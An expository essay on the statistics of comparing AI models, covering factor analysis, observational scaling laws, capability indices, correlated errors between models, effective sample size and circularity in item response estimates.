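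Factor analysis across models can also miss an ability that several subjects depend on. Suppose that history and law questions both require careful reading, and that every model in a sample reads equally well. Reading can't appear as a factor, because it doesn't vary between the models. But damaging one model's ability to read would lower its scores in both subjects.

To test whether a model's skills depend on one another, researchers could make several copies of it, train each copy on a different skill and measure how its other skills change. If training in programming also raised scores in history and law, that would be evidence of an ability that the three share. Following one model through its training wouldn't be enough, because all its skills would probably improve even if learning one did nothing for the others, just as both skills grow with size in the example. Kearns likewise says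 that his results don't establish causes, and suggests intervening on the parts of a model linked to particular capabilities.

Burnell and colleagues found that models with instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) tended to score higher on the reasoning factor and lower on the language-modelling factor, with correlations of 0.44 and −0.50. They suggest that a change that improves one ability may impair another. But the instruction-tuned models in their sample also differed from the others in developer, size and release date. The sample includes versions of GPT-3 of the same size with and without instruction tuning, and comparing those would give better evidence of what the training does to a particular model.

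Defenders of factor analysis can reply that a factor can be useful without describing a mechanism. Krakauer distinguishes *g* as a statistical summary of test scores from *g* as a cause of them, and a summary can still predict. Someone who knew only that model B's programming score was 40 could use the other three models' scores to predict its history score correctly, even though neither skill affects the other.

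The accuracy of such predictions for one model depends on how much variance the factor leaves unexplained. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the standard deviation of scores on a test averaged about 20 points, and the general factor left 34.4% of the variance unexplained. If a developer knew exactly where its model stood on that factor, its predictions for individual tests would typically be off by about 20 × √0.344, or 12 points. That is accurate enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but probably not to rank two frontier models on a particular skill.

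The predictions also depend on the new model being exchangeable with the earlier ones. Extra training on one skill can make this untrue, as it did for model C. Epoch AI notes that developers are investing heavily in training data for particular industries. If the gains from this data don't spread to other tasks, the general factor will predict a new model's abilities less accurately.

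## Can scores from other models predict a new one?

Because benchmark scores correlate across models, a developer can estimate a new model's score on a test without running it. The developer runs the model on some cheap benchmarks, then looks at how earlier models with similar scores did on the expensive test. A single general factor predicts scores on individual tests only roughly. Other methods use several summary scores or account for each benchmark's difficulty, and researchers have tried using some of them to predict strong models' scores from those of weak models.

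### Observational scaling laws

An ordinary scaling law describes how a model's errors fall as its developer uses more computing power, or compute, to train it. Researchers train a family of models, which share a training recipe but differ in size, then plot their errors against compute and extend the line to predict the errors of a larger model. The line holds only for that family. Most open families have too few members for a reliable line, and training more models is expensive.

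In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) proposed predicting a language model's performance from the benchmark results of many models that other people had already trained. Their method, called an observational scaling law, reduces those results to a few summary scores and bases its predictions on them. They collected results for 77 open models from 21 families on eight benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and truthfulness.

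The summary scores are principal components, which are weighted sums of the benchmark scores. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpret these three as general capability, reasoning and programming. To predict performance on a new task, they fit an equation to the models that have already attempted it:

log-odds of success = a + b₁ × component 1 + b₂ × component 2 + b₃ × component 3

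The log-odds keep the predicted success rate between 0 and 100%. A second equation connects each component to training compute:

component = family's starting level + family's efficiency × log(compute)

The starting level and the efficiency differ between families, but the first equation is the same for all of them. In other words, two models with the same three components should do equally well on the new task, even if one took ten times as much compute to train. Some of the data show why compute alone is a poor guide across families:

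| Model | Training compute (10²¹ operations) | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 23 | 58% |
| Llama-2 7B | 84 | 44% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 168 | 62% |
| BLOOM 176B | 387 | 31% |
| Llama-2 70B | 840 | 70% |

BLOOM used over four times as much compute as the smaller Llama-2 model and scored 13 points lower. Phi-2 did better than its compute would suggest, probably because its total leaves out the compute used to generate its artificial training text. Within most model families, however, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, which accounted for more than 90% of its variation.

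Ruan and colleagues also express each model's capability as the compute that a Llama-2 model would need to match it. For a task in which the model unscrambles words, their fitted equation becomes:

log-odds of success = 2.00 × log₁₀(C) − 6.11

C is the Llama-2 equivalent compute in units of 10²¹ operations. The predictions for four values of C are:

| Llama-2 equivalent compute | Predicted success rate |
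|---|---|
| 8.4 | 1% |
| 84 (Llama-2 7B) | 9% |
| 840 (Llama-2 70B) | 44% |
| 8,400 | 85% |

Researchers had called word unscrambling an "emergent" ability, one that small models show no sign of and that appears suddenly in large models. The jump from 9% to 44% would look sudden in results from only three or four models, but results from dozens of models fill in most of the points in between and follow a smooth S-shaped curve.

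### From weaker models to stronger ones

To test their method, Ruan and colleagues fitted the equations to the 47 models that used no more compute than Llama-2 7B, then predicted the results of the other 30. They calculated the components from the 47 weaker models alone, so that no information about the stronger ones could leak into the predictions. On two arithmetic tasks, many of the 47 already scored nearly perfectly, which made prediction too easy, so for these tasks they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of its original value and left out the mathematics benchmark.

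They used average squared error to compare predictions from the components with those from compute or parameter count. The components gave a lower overall error in seven of eight comparisons, which covered four supposedly emergent tasks and two ways of choosing which strong models to hold out. This shows that benchmark scores predict better across families than compute or parameter count, but the error may still be too large for some purposes, such as deciding whether a model will cross a safety threshold.

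There is less evidence for agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions. Ruan and colleagues held out only the best tenth of the models, GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on another. The predictions were accurate, even though the held-out models scored more than 10 points above the rest. When they held out the best fifth on the first benchmark, the predictions were somewhat too low, because a fit on weaker models had less information about the top of the curve.

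A stricter test uses models that didn't exist when the researchers made their predictions. Ruan and colleagues published their equations in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions for the emergent tasks held up well. The predictions for school mathematics problems were less accurate when the models answered without first writing out their reasoning, but they still followed the general trend and were more accurate than predictions from compute.

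The method can also fail when the benchmarks don't cover the relevant skill. In one task, models had to convert text into phonetic symbols, and the predicted curve didn't match the actual one. Ruan and colleagues suggest that their eight benchmarks contained too little information about that skill. A developer could have the same problem when predicting an unusual dangerous ability, and adding more models to the analysis wouldn't solve it.

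All of these predictions use the new model's own benchmark scores. This is an advantage for models like GPT-4, whose developer hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train them. But it means the method can't predict on its own how a model will perform before it is trained. To do that, a developer first has to estimate the model's components from its planned compute and the smaller models in its family, and any error in that estimate carries over to the final prediction.

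The choice of earlier models matters more than their number. Ruan and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy from 12 well-chosen models as from all 47, whereas 16 models chosen at random did much worse. They select models that differ widely in their components, since the slope of a line is hard to estimate from points that are close together. The recommended sets therefore include strong models, weak models and models specialized for programming. A developer who used only the models most similar to its own would have a more natural reference class but a less certain estimate of the slope.

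### Predicting a new task

Kearns objects that principal component analysis treats all variation in scores as variation in ability. Some of the variation in scores comes from quirks of individual benchmarks, such as the wording of their instructions, and won't carry over to a new task. Factor analysis can put this variation in a remainder term, separate from ability.

Principal component analysis and factor analysis can weight the same benchmarks very differently. Suppose two benchmarks respond equally to an ability whose variance is 1, but the first has an error variance of 0.25 and the second an error variance of 4. If the scores aren't rescaled, and Ruan and colleagues don't rescale them, the first principal component gives the second benchmark four times as much weight as the first because its scores vary more. The component would then mostly reflect the second benchmark's errors. A factor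 analysis that estimated the error variances correctly would give the second benchmark one sixteenth as much weight as the first.

Kearns tested whether this matters for prediction by comparing observational scaling laws with his structured capabilities model, which adds model size to factor analysis. He fitted both to the same scores and used each method's capability estimates to predict scores on individual held-out tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. He reports that his model's predictions were more accurate.

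This supports his objection, but his method differs from the other both in its error terms and in using the number of parameters to estimate capabilities, so the improvement could come from either change. The held-out tasks also come from the same collection as the others and have the same multiple-choice format. A developer usually wants to predict something less similar, such as success on a long software task from scores on exam questions.

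### Placing a model on a common scale

Observational scaling laws need a nearly complete table of scores, with every model tested on the same benchmarks. Such tables rarely exist for frontier models, because developers stop using old benchmarks once scores approach 100%, and nobody runs old models on most new benchmarks.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a method that works with an incomplete table. Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new results appear. The method resembles an item response model, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. It assumes that one number describes each model's capability:

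log-odds of score = slope × (capability − difficulty)

Every benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise above that. A computer program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about 80% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had no score. The calculation doesn't use the models' release dates or training compute.

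The equation depends only on the gap between capability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would not change the predicted scores. Neither would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Researchers therefore have to fix the scale by convention, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. They also tried fixing the capabilities of two models instead. The published index uses a different scale from the paper to make its values easier to read.

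Once the benchmarks have their difficulties and slopes, a few scores are enough to place a new model. In this invented example, each benchmark has a slope of 2:

| Benchmark | Difficulty | New model's score | Capability implied by that score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 90% | 2.60 |
| B | 2.5 | 60% | 2.70 |
| C | 3.5 | 10% | 2.40 |

The capability that best fits all three scores is about 2.64. Benchmark B has the most influence on this estimate because its score is nearest to 50%. On a fourth benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2, the model should score about 33%. The developer can also compare the model with models that took entirely different benchmarks, if some other models took benchmarks from both sets.

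### How accurate are the predictions?

Ho and colleagues checked their method by hiding a tenth of the data at a time and predicting it from the rest. The average squared error was 0.0098, so a prediction was typically off by about 10 percentage points. If the errors follow a bell curve, a predicted score of 50% has a 95% interval of roughly 31% to 69%. Running the model on 500 questions instead would give an interval of about ±4 points. The prediction is therefore useful mainly when the test is expensive, slow or not yet available.

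This check is also easier than predicting an entirely new model's scores. A model whose score is hidden still has other scores in the table, and some of the models used to predict the hidden score may be newer and stronger than that model.

Prediction errors tend to be similar for models from the same developer. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software problems, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves recognising places in pictures. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A single number can't represent these differences, so a developer should check the prediction errors for its own earlier models. If the predictions were consistently too low on programming, the next one probably will be too, unless the developer has changed how it trains its models.

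Another check is whether capability predicts a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. Ho and colleagues took time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and fitted a line to about 60% of the models, chosen at random. When they tested the line on the rest, capability predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. The median R² was 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test. FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

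A high R² on a logarithmic scale can still leave a large error in hours. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula in which a model with 0.2 units more capability has a time horizon about twice as long. For comparison, GPT-5 was 0.14 units above o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

Predictions can also go wrong if a developer has trained its model to do well on popular benchmarks, or if the benchmark questions were in the training data. Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities of many models twice, once from benchmarks that leading developers publicise and once from ones they don't. The estimates from publicised benchmarks averaged 0.12 units higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap for an individual model could still be much larger, and a developer can make the same comparison for its own model.

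### Borrowing strength from similar models

A developer with only a few noisy results for a new model can combine them with what it knows about similar models, which statisticians call borrowing strength. Kelley's formula is a simple way to do this. The developer takes the group average from the similar models, and calculates the reliability coefficient from the variance among those models and the error variance of the new model's own estimate. The noisier that estimate is, the closer the result stays to the group average.

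The fit by Ho and colleagues has a similar feature, a penalty for large values that pulls estimates towards zero. It has the most effect on models with little evidence of their own. The researchers also left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because including them produced more implausibly high or low capability estimates.

In this example, a group of peer models has an average capability of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The table shows the combined estimates for an ordinary model and an exceptional one.

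| | Ordinary model | Exceptional model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own estimate | 2.40 | 3.00 |
| Combined estimate, if the standard error is 0.1 | 2.38 | 2.86 |
| Combined estimate, if the standard error is 0.2 | 2.35 | 2.65 |

The adjustment is proportional to a model's distance from the average, so it is seven times as large for the exceptional model. With a standard error of 0.2, the exceptional model loses 0.35 units. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so this adjustment equals more than seven months of progress.

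The adjustment is worth making for the group as a whole because it halves the average squared error when the standard error is 0.2. But it helps only models whose true capability is within about 0.35 units of the average. It increases the expected error for models further away, and for a model whose true capability is 3.0, the squared error more than triples.

A statistician could reply that 3.0 is only the developer's noisy estimate of the model's true capability, and that an estimate so far above those of its peers is probably too high. This reply is correct if the model is exchangeable with its peers. When 100 similar models each take a noisy test, the best result usually reflects good luck as well as high capability.

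The developer of a frontier model often has reason to reject that assumption. If it used ten times as much compute as anyone else, it should have expected a capability well above 2.3 before running any tests. It can instead pull the estimate towards a prediction for models trained with that much compute. Suppose the prediction is 2.9 and models usually fall within 0.2 units of such predictions. If the standard error of the model's own estimate is 0.2, the combined estimate is 2.95 instead of 2.65. This result depends on whether the relationship between compute and capability still holds at this scale.

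More testing makes the estimate depend less on either choice. If the standard error falls to 0.05, the estimate is 2.96 with the original peers and 2.99 with the prediction from compute. A developer checking for a dangerous ability also has a reason to publish the unadjusted estimate, because moving an unusually capable model's score towards those of its peers makes the model look safer.

### Models beyond the existing range

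A new frontier model is usually more capable than every model used to fit the equations. Old benchmarks are then too easy for it, and researchers know little about how difficult the new benchmarks are.

On an easy benchmark, a single answer can change the estimate of a model's capability considerably. With 100 questions and a slope of 2, going from 98% to 99% raises the estimate by 0.35 units. Mistakes in the answer key add further error. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong, a perfect model will score about 95%, and its estimated capability will be only 1.5 units above the benchmark's difficulty, however capable it is.

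On a hard benchmark, nearly all the existing scores are close to zero, so many different curves fit them. The two curves below, for an invented benchmark, both predict 5% for the best existing model, whose capability is 2.5.

| | Slope 2, difficulty 3.97 | Slope 4, difficulty 3.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Older model (capability 2.0) | 2% | 1% |
| Best existing model (capability 2.5) | 5% | 5% |
| New model (capability 3.2) | 18% | 46% |

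For the existing models, the two curves differ by about one question in 100, which is too little to tell them apart. But their predictions for the new model are 28 points apart, even though the example assumes the developer knows its capability exactly. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem and think their estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high. If so, a new model would do better on these benchmarks than its capability suggests.

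Ruan and colleagues had the same difficulty with harder science and mathematics benchmarks, where they had to include stronger models in the fit because the weaker ones scored barely above chance. This is a serious limitation for safety tests, which often measure abilities that no existing model has much of. The prediction becomes reliable only after some models have begun to succeed, and a developer may already have released one of them by then.

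Developers can also extend the trend in capability over time, which requires no scores from the new model. In the data that Ho and colleagues collected from 2023 onwards, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Adding the sparser data from earlier years lowers the estimate to 0.42. After three years, forecasts from the two rates would differ by 0.39 units, which corresponds to a fourfold difference in time horizon.

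The 95% interval covers uncertainty about the past trend but not the possibility that the trend will change. Ho and colleagues tested how their forecast would handle such a change by using the trend up to September 2024 to predict the following year. They chose that date because it was especially difficult to forecast from. Developers had begun releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and every model that later raised the frontier was of this type. The forecast was only slightly too low, which is encouraging.

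It is harder to notice such a change quickly. Ho and colleagues wrote a program to look for sudden accelerations. In simulations, it usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations where none had happened. A developer whose new model scores well above the trend therefore can't tell from that one result whether progress has sped up, and has to run the model on the tests that matter.

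## Are AI models a sample from any population?

Researchers who extract factors from many models' scores, or use those scores to predict a new model's scores, usually treat the models they have as a sample. Inference from a sample requires a population, which is the group the conclusion is about. The researchers must also know how its members got into the sample, or have good reason to think that this doesn't affect the result. Finally, the members must vary independently, or the researchers must account for the dependence between them.

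A pollster can meet all three requirements. Her population is everyone entitled to vote, and she picks 1,000 names at random from the electoral register. If she instead calls 250 households of four, she can adjust for relatives' tendency to vote alike. Each requirement is harder to meet with a set of AI models.

### Which population?

Burden doubts that frontier models form a population. Training one is so expensive that only a few exist at any scale, and nobody knows how similar two models would be if a developer trained the same design twice on the same data. Developers move on to a larger scale before anyone can see how much models of one size vary. Burden concludes that for now researchers should look for methods that don't need a population.

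There are thousands of smaller open models, but Kearns gives three reasons to doubt that even a large set of models represents a population. Developers may release only their successful models, the set changes quickly, and developers choose a model's size, which strongly affects most scores.

A study of language models done three years ago mostly describes models that few people still use, whereas human abilities change slowly enough that a study of people done ten years ago still describes roughly the same population.

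The average score of published models depends partly on how many models of each size developers decide to publish. Suppose 20 small models average 40% on a benchmark and 20 large ones average 80%, so the overall average is 60%. If a company publishes 20 more small models that also average 40%, the overall average falls to 53%, although no model has become worse.

Researchers can deal with changes over time and with size by narrowing their claims, for example to models of around 70 billion parameters released in 2025. However, each restriction leaves fewer models, which for frontier models soon leads back to Burden's problem.

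### Selection by release

The effect of releasing only successful models is harder to remove. Kearns cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which found that selective reporting had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between their replies.

Selection can also change the relationship between two abilities. Suppose that scores in programming and mathematics follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.7 across all the models companies train. If the companies release only the half with the best combined scores, the correlation among released models is about 0.35. It is lower because a model that is weak in one subject gets released only if it is strong in the other.

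Selecting which models to release can distort estimates of a safety test's accuracy even more. If a company holds back every model flagged by a backdoor test, any backdoored models that outside researchers later find among its released models will be ones the test missed. The test's sensitivity among released models is therefore 0, even if it caught nine out of ten backdoored models before release.

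If researchers knew the release rule and had the scores of the withheld models, they could correct for the selection. They could ignore the selection if release depended only on something unrelated to the scores, such as the marketing budget. Developers rarely publish enough about unreleased models for anyone to check whether either condition holds.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Separately trained models have a lot in common. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, points out that developers typically train them on similar text, such as the web archive Common Crawl, and that newer models learn partly from text written by older ones. Many open models also start from another model's weights.

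*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%.

On the Helm questions, two models from the same company agreed only 2.2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, after allowing for accuracy. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy. So the most capable models may be the least independent, even when different companies make them. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models would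 often agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for such mistakes in 15 small models that made rough estimates of quantities. The models' average errors on each question correlated at 0.83, or at 0.64 to 0.67 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them made little difference. Models from the same family weren't detectably more alike than models from different families, though 15 models are too few to rule out a modest family effect.

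Models could also agree on a wrong answer because it is tempting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it looked attractive. People might choose many of the same wrong options, so the figure doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from shared training.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for wrong answers that tempt many models. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question drew models to the same wrong answer. They then measured how much the pair agreed beyond that, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

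They also measured how similar the models' writing was by compressing their replies together, since shared patterns make the combined file smaller. The extra agreement averaged 0.17 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.09 for those with the least similar. Models therefore share more errors than the questions alone would produce, but this extra agreement is much smaller than the raw agreement.

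*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation would appear even without shared training, because surprising outcomes push every forecaster's error in the same direction. This effect would raise the correlation among human forecasters too, unless the human studies used more predictable questions.

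### Family trees from model outputs

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) estimates how closely models are related by adapting a method that geneticists use to compare populations. Geneticists record how common each variant of a gene is in each population. *PhyloLM* treats the start of a text as a gene and a model's continuation as a variant. Yax and colleagues gave each model 128 text openings, 32 times each, and compared the first four characters of the continuations. Two models count as close relatives if they tend to continue the same openings in the same way.

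One test used five models descended from Mistral 7B, whose developers had disclosed how they made them. With openings from mathematical texts, the method recovered the family tree exactly. With openings from computer code, it found the right branches but put the root in the wrong place. Across 111 open models and 45 closed ones, it mostly grouped models by family.

The similarities also predicted benchmark scores. Yax and colleagues left out one family at a time, fitted an equation to the other families and used it to predict the scores of the one left out. The predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.68 on average and accounted for about 48% of the variance. This makes it hard to treat the models' scores as independent.

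However, models can be similar without sharing ancestry. The method placed the OPT and Pythia models near one of the Falcon models, and Yax and colleagues attribute this to training on versions of Common Crawl. Capable models might also continue a mathematical text in similar ways because they predict the correct next steps. The tree therefore shows similarity more reliably than ancestry.

### How many independent models are 50 models?

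Statisticians express the cost of dependence as an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise average. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives it for repeated answers from one model, and the algebra is the same for scores from many models. Suppose that n models have scores with variance V, and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their total is n lots of V plus n(n − 1) lots of rV, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives:

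variance of the average = (V/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

For independent models, it would be V/n. The effective sample size is therefore:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Number of models | Effective size if r = 0.1 | Effective size if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 9.8 | 2.0 |

However many models a researcher tests, the effective sample size can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between the models' results. If r is 0.5, a researcher who tests 500 models learns hardly more about the average than one who tests 10.

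In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. The formula assumes that every pair of models has the same correlation. The actual correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a method without that assumption gave nearly the same answer. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% expected from independent judges with the same error rates.

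The result depends on which correlation goes into the formula. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.52 between the answers of five models, which makes them equivalent to 1.6 independent models. But the correlation between answers, unlike the correlation between errors, includes agreement on correct answers, so the formula would count five perfect models as one.

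Kohli's figure describes how models' errors move together from question to question, so it shows how many separate opinions a panel provides, but it doesn't give the number of independent models for every purpose. A researcher estimating the average safety score of a population of models needs to know how far the models' overall scores would move together if the field had developed differently. For example, all the scores might have been higher if every developer had relied on a different web archive. Nobody can measure that correlation, because the field has developed only once.

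The formula also applies only to an average. If two models' scores each have variance V and their correlation is r, the variance of their difference is 2V(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.5 halves it compared with uncorrelated scores. Shared influences therefore make it easier to tell which of two models is better, even though they make it harder to estimate how good models are in general.

### Allowing for relatives

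The simplest remedy is to remove near-copies, as Ilić and Gignac did when they cut 3,862 models to 591. This discards most of the data, and the result depends on how similar two models must be for one to be removed. Linguists have the same difficulty with languages such as Spanish and Italian, which resemble each other partly because both come from Latin. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (Macklin-Cordes, 2022) argues that picking a balanced set of languages discards most of the data and still never achieves independence.

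Another remedy keeps all the models but gives each family a random effect, an adjustment shared by its members. Suppose a set contains 40 versions of one model, which average 50%, and ten models from ten other families, which average 70%. The plain average is 54%. If members of a family are almost identical, the 40 versions count as little more than one case and the average is about 68%. The researcher still has to decide which population the claim is about, because 54% describes the models on the list and 68% describes the typical family.

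Random effects need many groups, because the method has to estimate how much the groups vary. *DEPART* (2026) uses random effects for individual models in a study of 54 languages, but it has only seven models, two more than the five that gave Gringras such a wide interval for the reliability coefficient.

*Computational Typology* (2025) describes two further weaknesses of family effects in linguistics. They treat all members of a family as equally related, and they assume that relatives are equally alike in every family. With AI models, family effects also miss similarities between families. If the most accurate models make similar mistakes whoever built them, adding a term for the developer won't account for that similarity.

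Biologists have a more detailed method. In 1985, Joseph Felsenstein proposed using the differences between related species, because two species that split recently have had little time to develop separately. An invented example applies his idea to four models from two families:

| Model | Mathematics score | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 20 | 30 |
| X2 | 24 | 28 |
| Y1 | 60 | 70 |
| Y2 | 64 | 68 |

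Across the four models, the two scores have a correlation of 0.99. But the tree contains only three independent comparisons. Within each family, the model that is 4 points better at mathematics is 2 points less truthful. The two families' averages differ by 40 points on each score.

Felsenstein's method divides each difference by the typical size of a difference after the same amount of separate development. Suppose the families developed separately for 100 units of time, and the two members of each family for one more unit. The correlation then falls to about zero, because the one large difference between families counts for no more than the two small differences within them.

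The method keeps all the data, but it needs a tree with a length for every branch. In its basic form, it also assumes that traits drift at random at a steady rate. A week of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour more than months of earlier training, so neither time nor compute is an obvious measure of branch length. Developers sometimes merge two models into one, which then has two parents. Models trained from scratch have no common ancestor, although they may learn from much of the same text. The method therefore suits families of open models better than frontier models.

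### A complete list of models

Defenders of studies across many models can reply that these studies don't need a sample. When a country's census counts every inhabitant, the average age calculated from it has no sampling error. Similarly, if researchers test every frontier model, the correlation between two benchmarks across those models is a fact about them. It doesn't matter whether the models are independent, or why there are so few.

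This is a good defence of many published results. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models on 1,497 questions and treats only the questions as a sample, so its margins of error show how the comparison between those six might change with other questions. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports effects for each model and states that "Models are not random population draws".

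A census also settles claims that something exists. As Milička notes, a single model is enough to show that some model can do a task.

The list has to include every model the question is about, though. A list of all released models is a census of releases, but it omits models that companies trained and didn't release, so it doesn't remove selection by release. As with factor analysis, a correlation between two abilities across today's models doesn't show that improving one would improve the other.

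### The next model

A developer usually wants to know about a model that hasn't been tested yet. Suppose all 20 existing frontier models refuse to help with some dangerous task. The refusal rate among them is 100%, with no margin of error. But whether the 21st will refuse depends on whether it is exchangeable with the other 20, which can't be determined from the count.

Dependence among models makes their scores differ less from one another. Suppose that scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points across all the models that developers might have built, and that the scores of any two of the 50 existing models have a correlation of 0.5 because of what the models share. The shared influences move all 50 scores together, so the standard deviation among them is only about 7.1 points. The table shows the typical error from using their average to predict the next model's score.

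| The next model | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Shares the same influences as the other 50 | 7.1 points |
| Shares none of them | 12.3 points |

If the next model is as correlated with the others as they are with one another, the prediction is more accurate than it would be with 50 independent models, where the typical error would be 10.1 points. Fifty correlated models can therefore predict a 51st of the same kind well, even though they estimate a general average only as precisely as two independent models would.

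When a developer changes something that all the earlier models had in common, such as the training method, the typical error rises to 12.3 points. The 50 scores vary by 7.1 points with or without such a change, so researchers can't use them to predict the larger error. Researchers could check how well predictions held up after earlier changes of this kind, such as the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. But there have been few such changes to study, and each counts as one case, however many models came after it.

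## When does scoring models against each other become circular?

Many methods for comparing AI models use the same results twice. Researchers judge how hard a question is by how many models solve it, and then judge a model by how many hard questions it solves. Epoch AI says its capabilities index rates a model as more capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark as more difficult if capable models score badly on it.

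Similar loops occur in how researchers choose benchmarks, check them against each other, and estimate a test's accuracy when nobody knows which models are faulty. Some of these loops are harmless, but others can hide large errors.

### Difficulty that depends on the other models

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, call a measure populational if its value for one system depends on which other systems are in the study. They fitted an item response model to the results of about 40 game-playing programs on Atari video games. They point out that, oddly, a program's estimated ability at a single-player game can change when researchers add other programs to the study, as if the programs had been playing against each other.

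This happens because the calculation uses abilities and difficulties to estimate each other, with no outside information about either. It starts with a rough guess at the abilities, such as the number of games each program won. It then finds the difficulties that best fit those abilities, then the abilities that best fit those difficulties, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle.

Suppose 2 of 10 models solve an item. Ten stronger models then join the study and all of them solve it, so 12 of 20 models now do. The failure rate has fallen from 80% to 40%, although the item is the same.

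Item response theory handles this objection well by defining difficulty as a position on the same scale as ability, rather than as a failure rate. If the original ten models are equally able, a success rate of 20% puts the item 1.39 units above them, in log-odds. Suppose the other items show that the new models are 5 units more able. They should then solve this item 97% of the time, so ten successes out of ten are unsurprising, and the item's position doesn't need to change.

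The printed numbers may still change, because many programs set the average ability to zero:

| | Ten models | Twenty models |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of the original models | 0 | −2.50 |
| Ability of the new models | – | 2.50 |
| Difficulty of the item | 1.39 | −1.11 |
| Gap between the item and the original models | 1.39 | 1.39 |

Everything has moved down by 2.5 units, but the gap is the same. Some programs also set the standard deviation of the abilities to 1, which changes the size of the unit. If the item response model fits, any group of subjects gives the same difficulties, apart from the scale's origin and unit, a property psychologists call parameter invariance. In that case, adding models makes the estimates more precise and does no harm.

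### When different models find different items hard

Invariance fails if an item is harder for some models than for others of the same ability. Suppose two developers' models are equally able overall, but on one item the first developer's models succeed 80% of the time and the second developer's only 20%. With ten models from each, the overall success rate on that item is 50%. If the second developer releases 30 more such models, the rate falls to 32% and the item's estimated difficulty rises by 0.75 units. Changing the scale's origin or unit can't undo this, because the estimated difficulties of items that suit both developers' models equally haven't changed.

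This probably affects real indices. Claude models, for example, do better on SWE-bench Verified than their general capability predicts. If Epoch AI added many Claude models to its data, that benchmark would look easier, and a given score on it would imply lower capability.

In 4 of the 41 Atari games that Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo could analyse, weaker programs succeeded more often than stronger ones. One was *Tennis*, perhaps because a simple program can avoid heavy losses by never serving. The item response model lowers a program's estimated ability when it succeeds at such a game. A program that had learned to play *Tennis* well would therefore be rated lower because most other strong programs had not.

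Researchers can look for such items by estimating the difficulties separately from two groups of models and plotting one set of estimates against the other. If invariance holds, the points lie close to a straight line. But each group needs enough models to give reasonably precise estimates, and no developer has that many frontier models.

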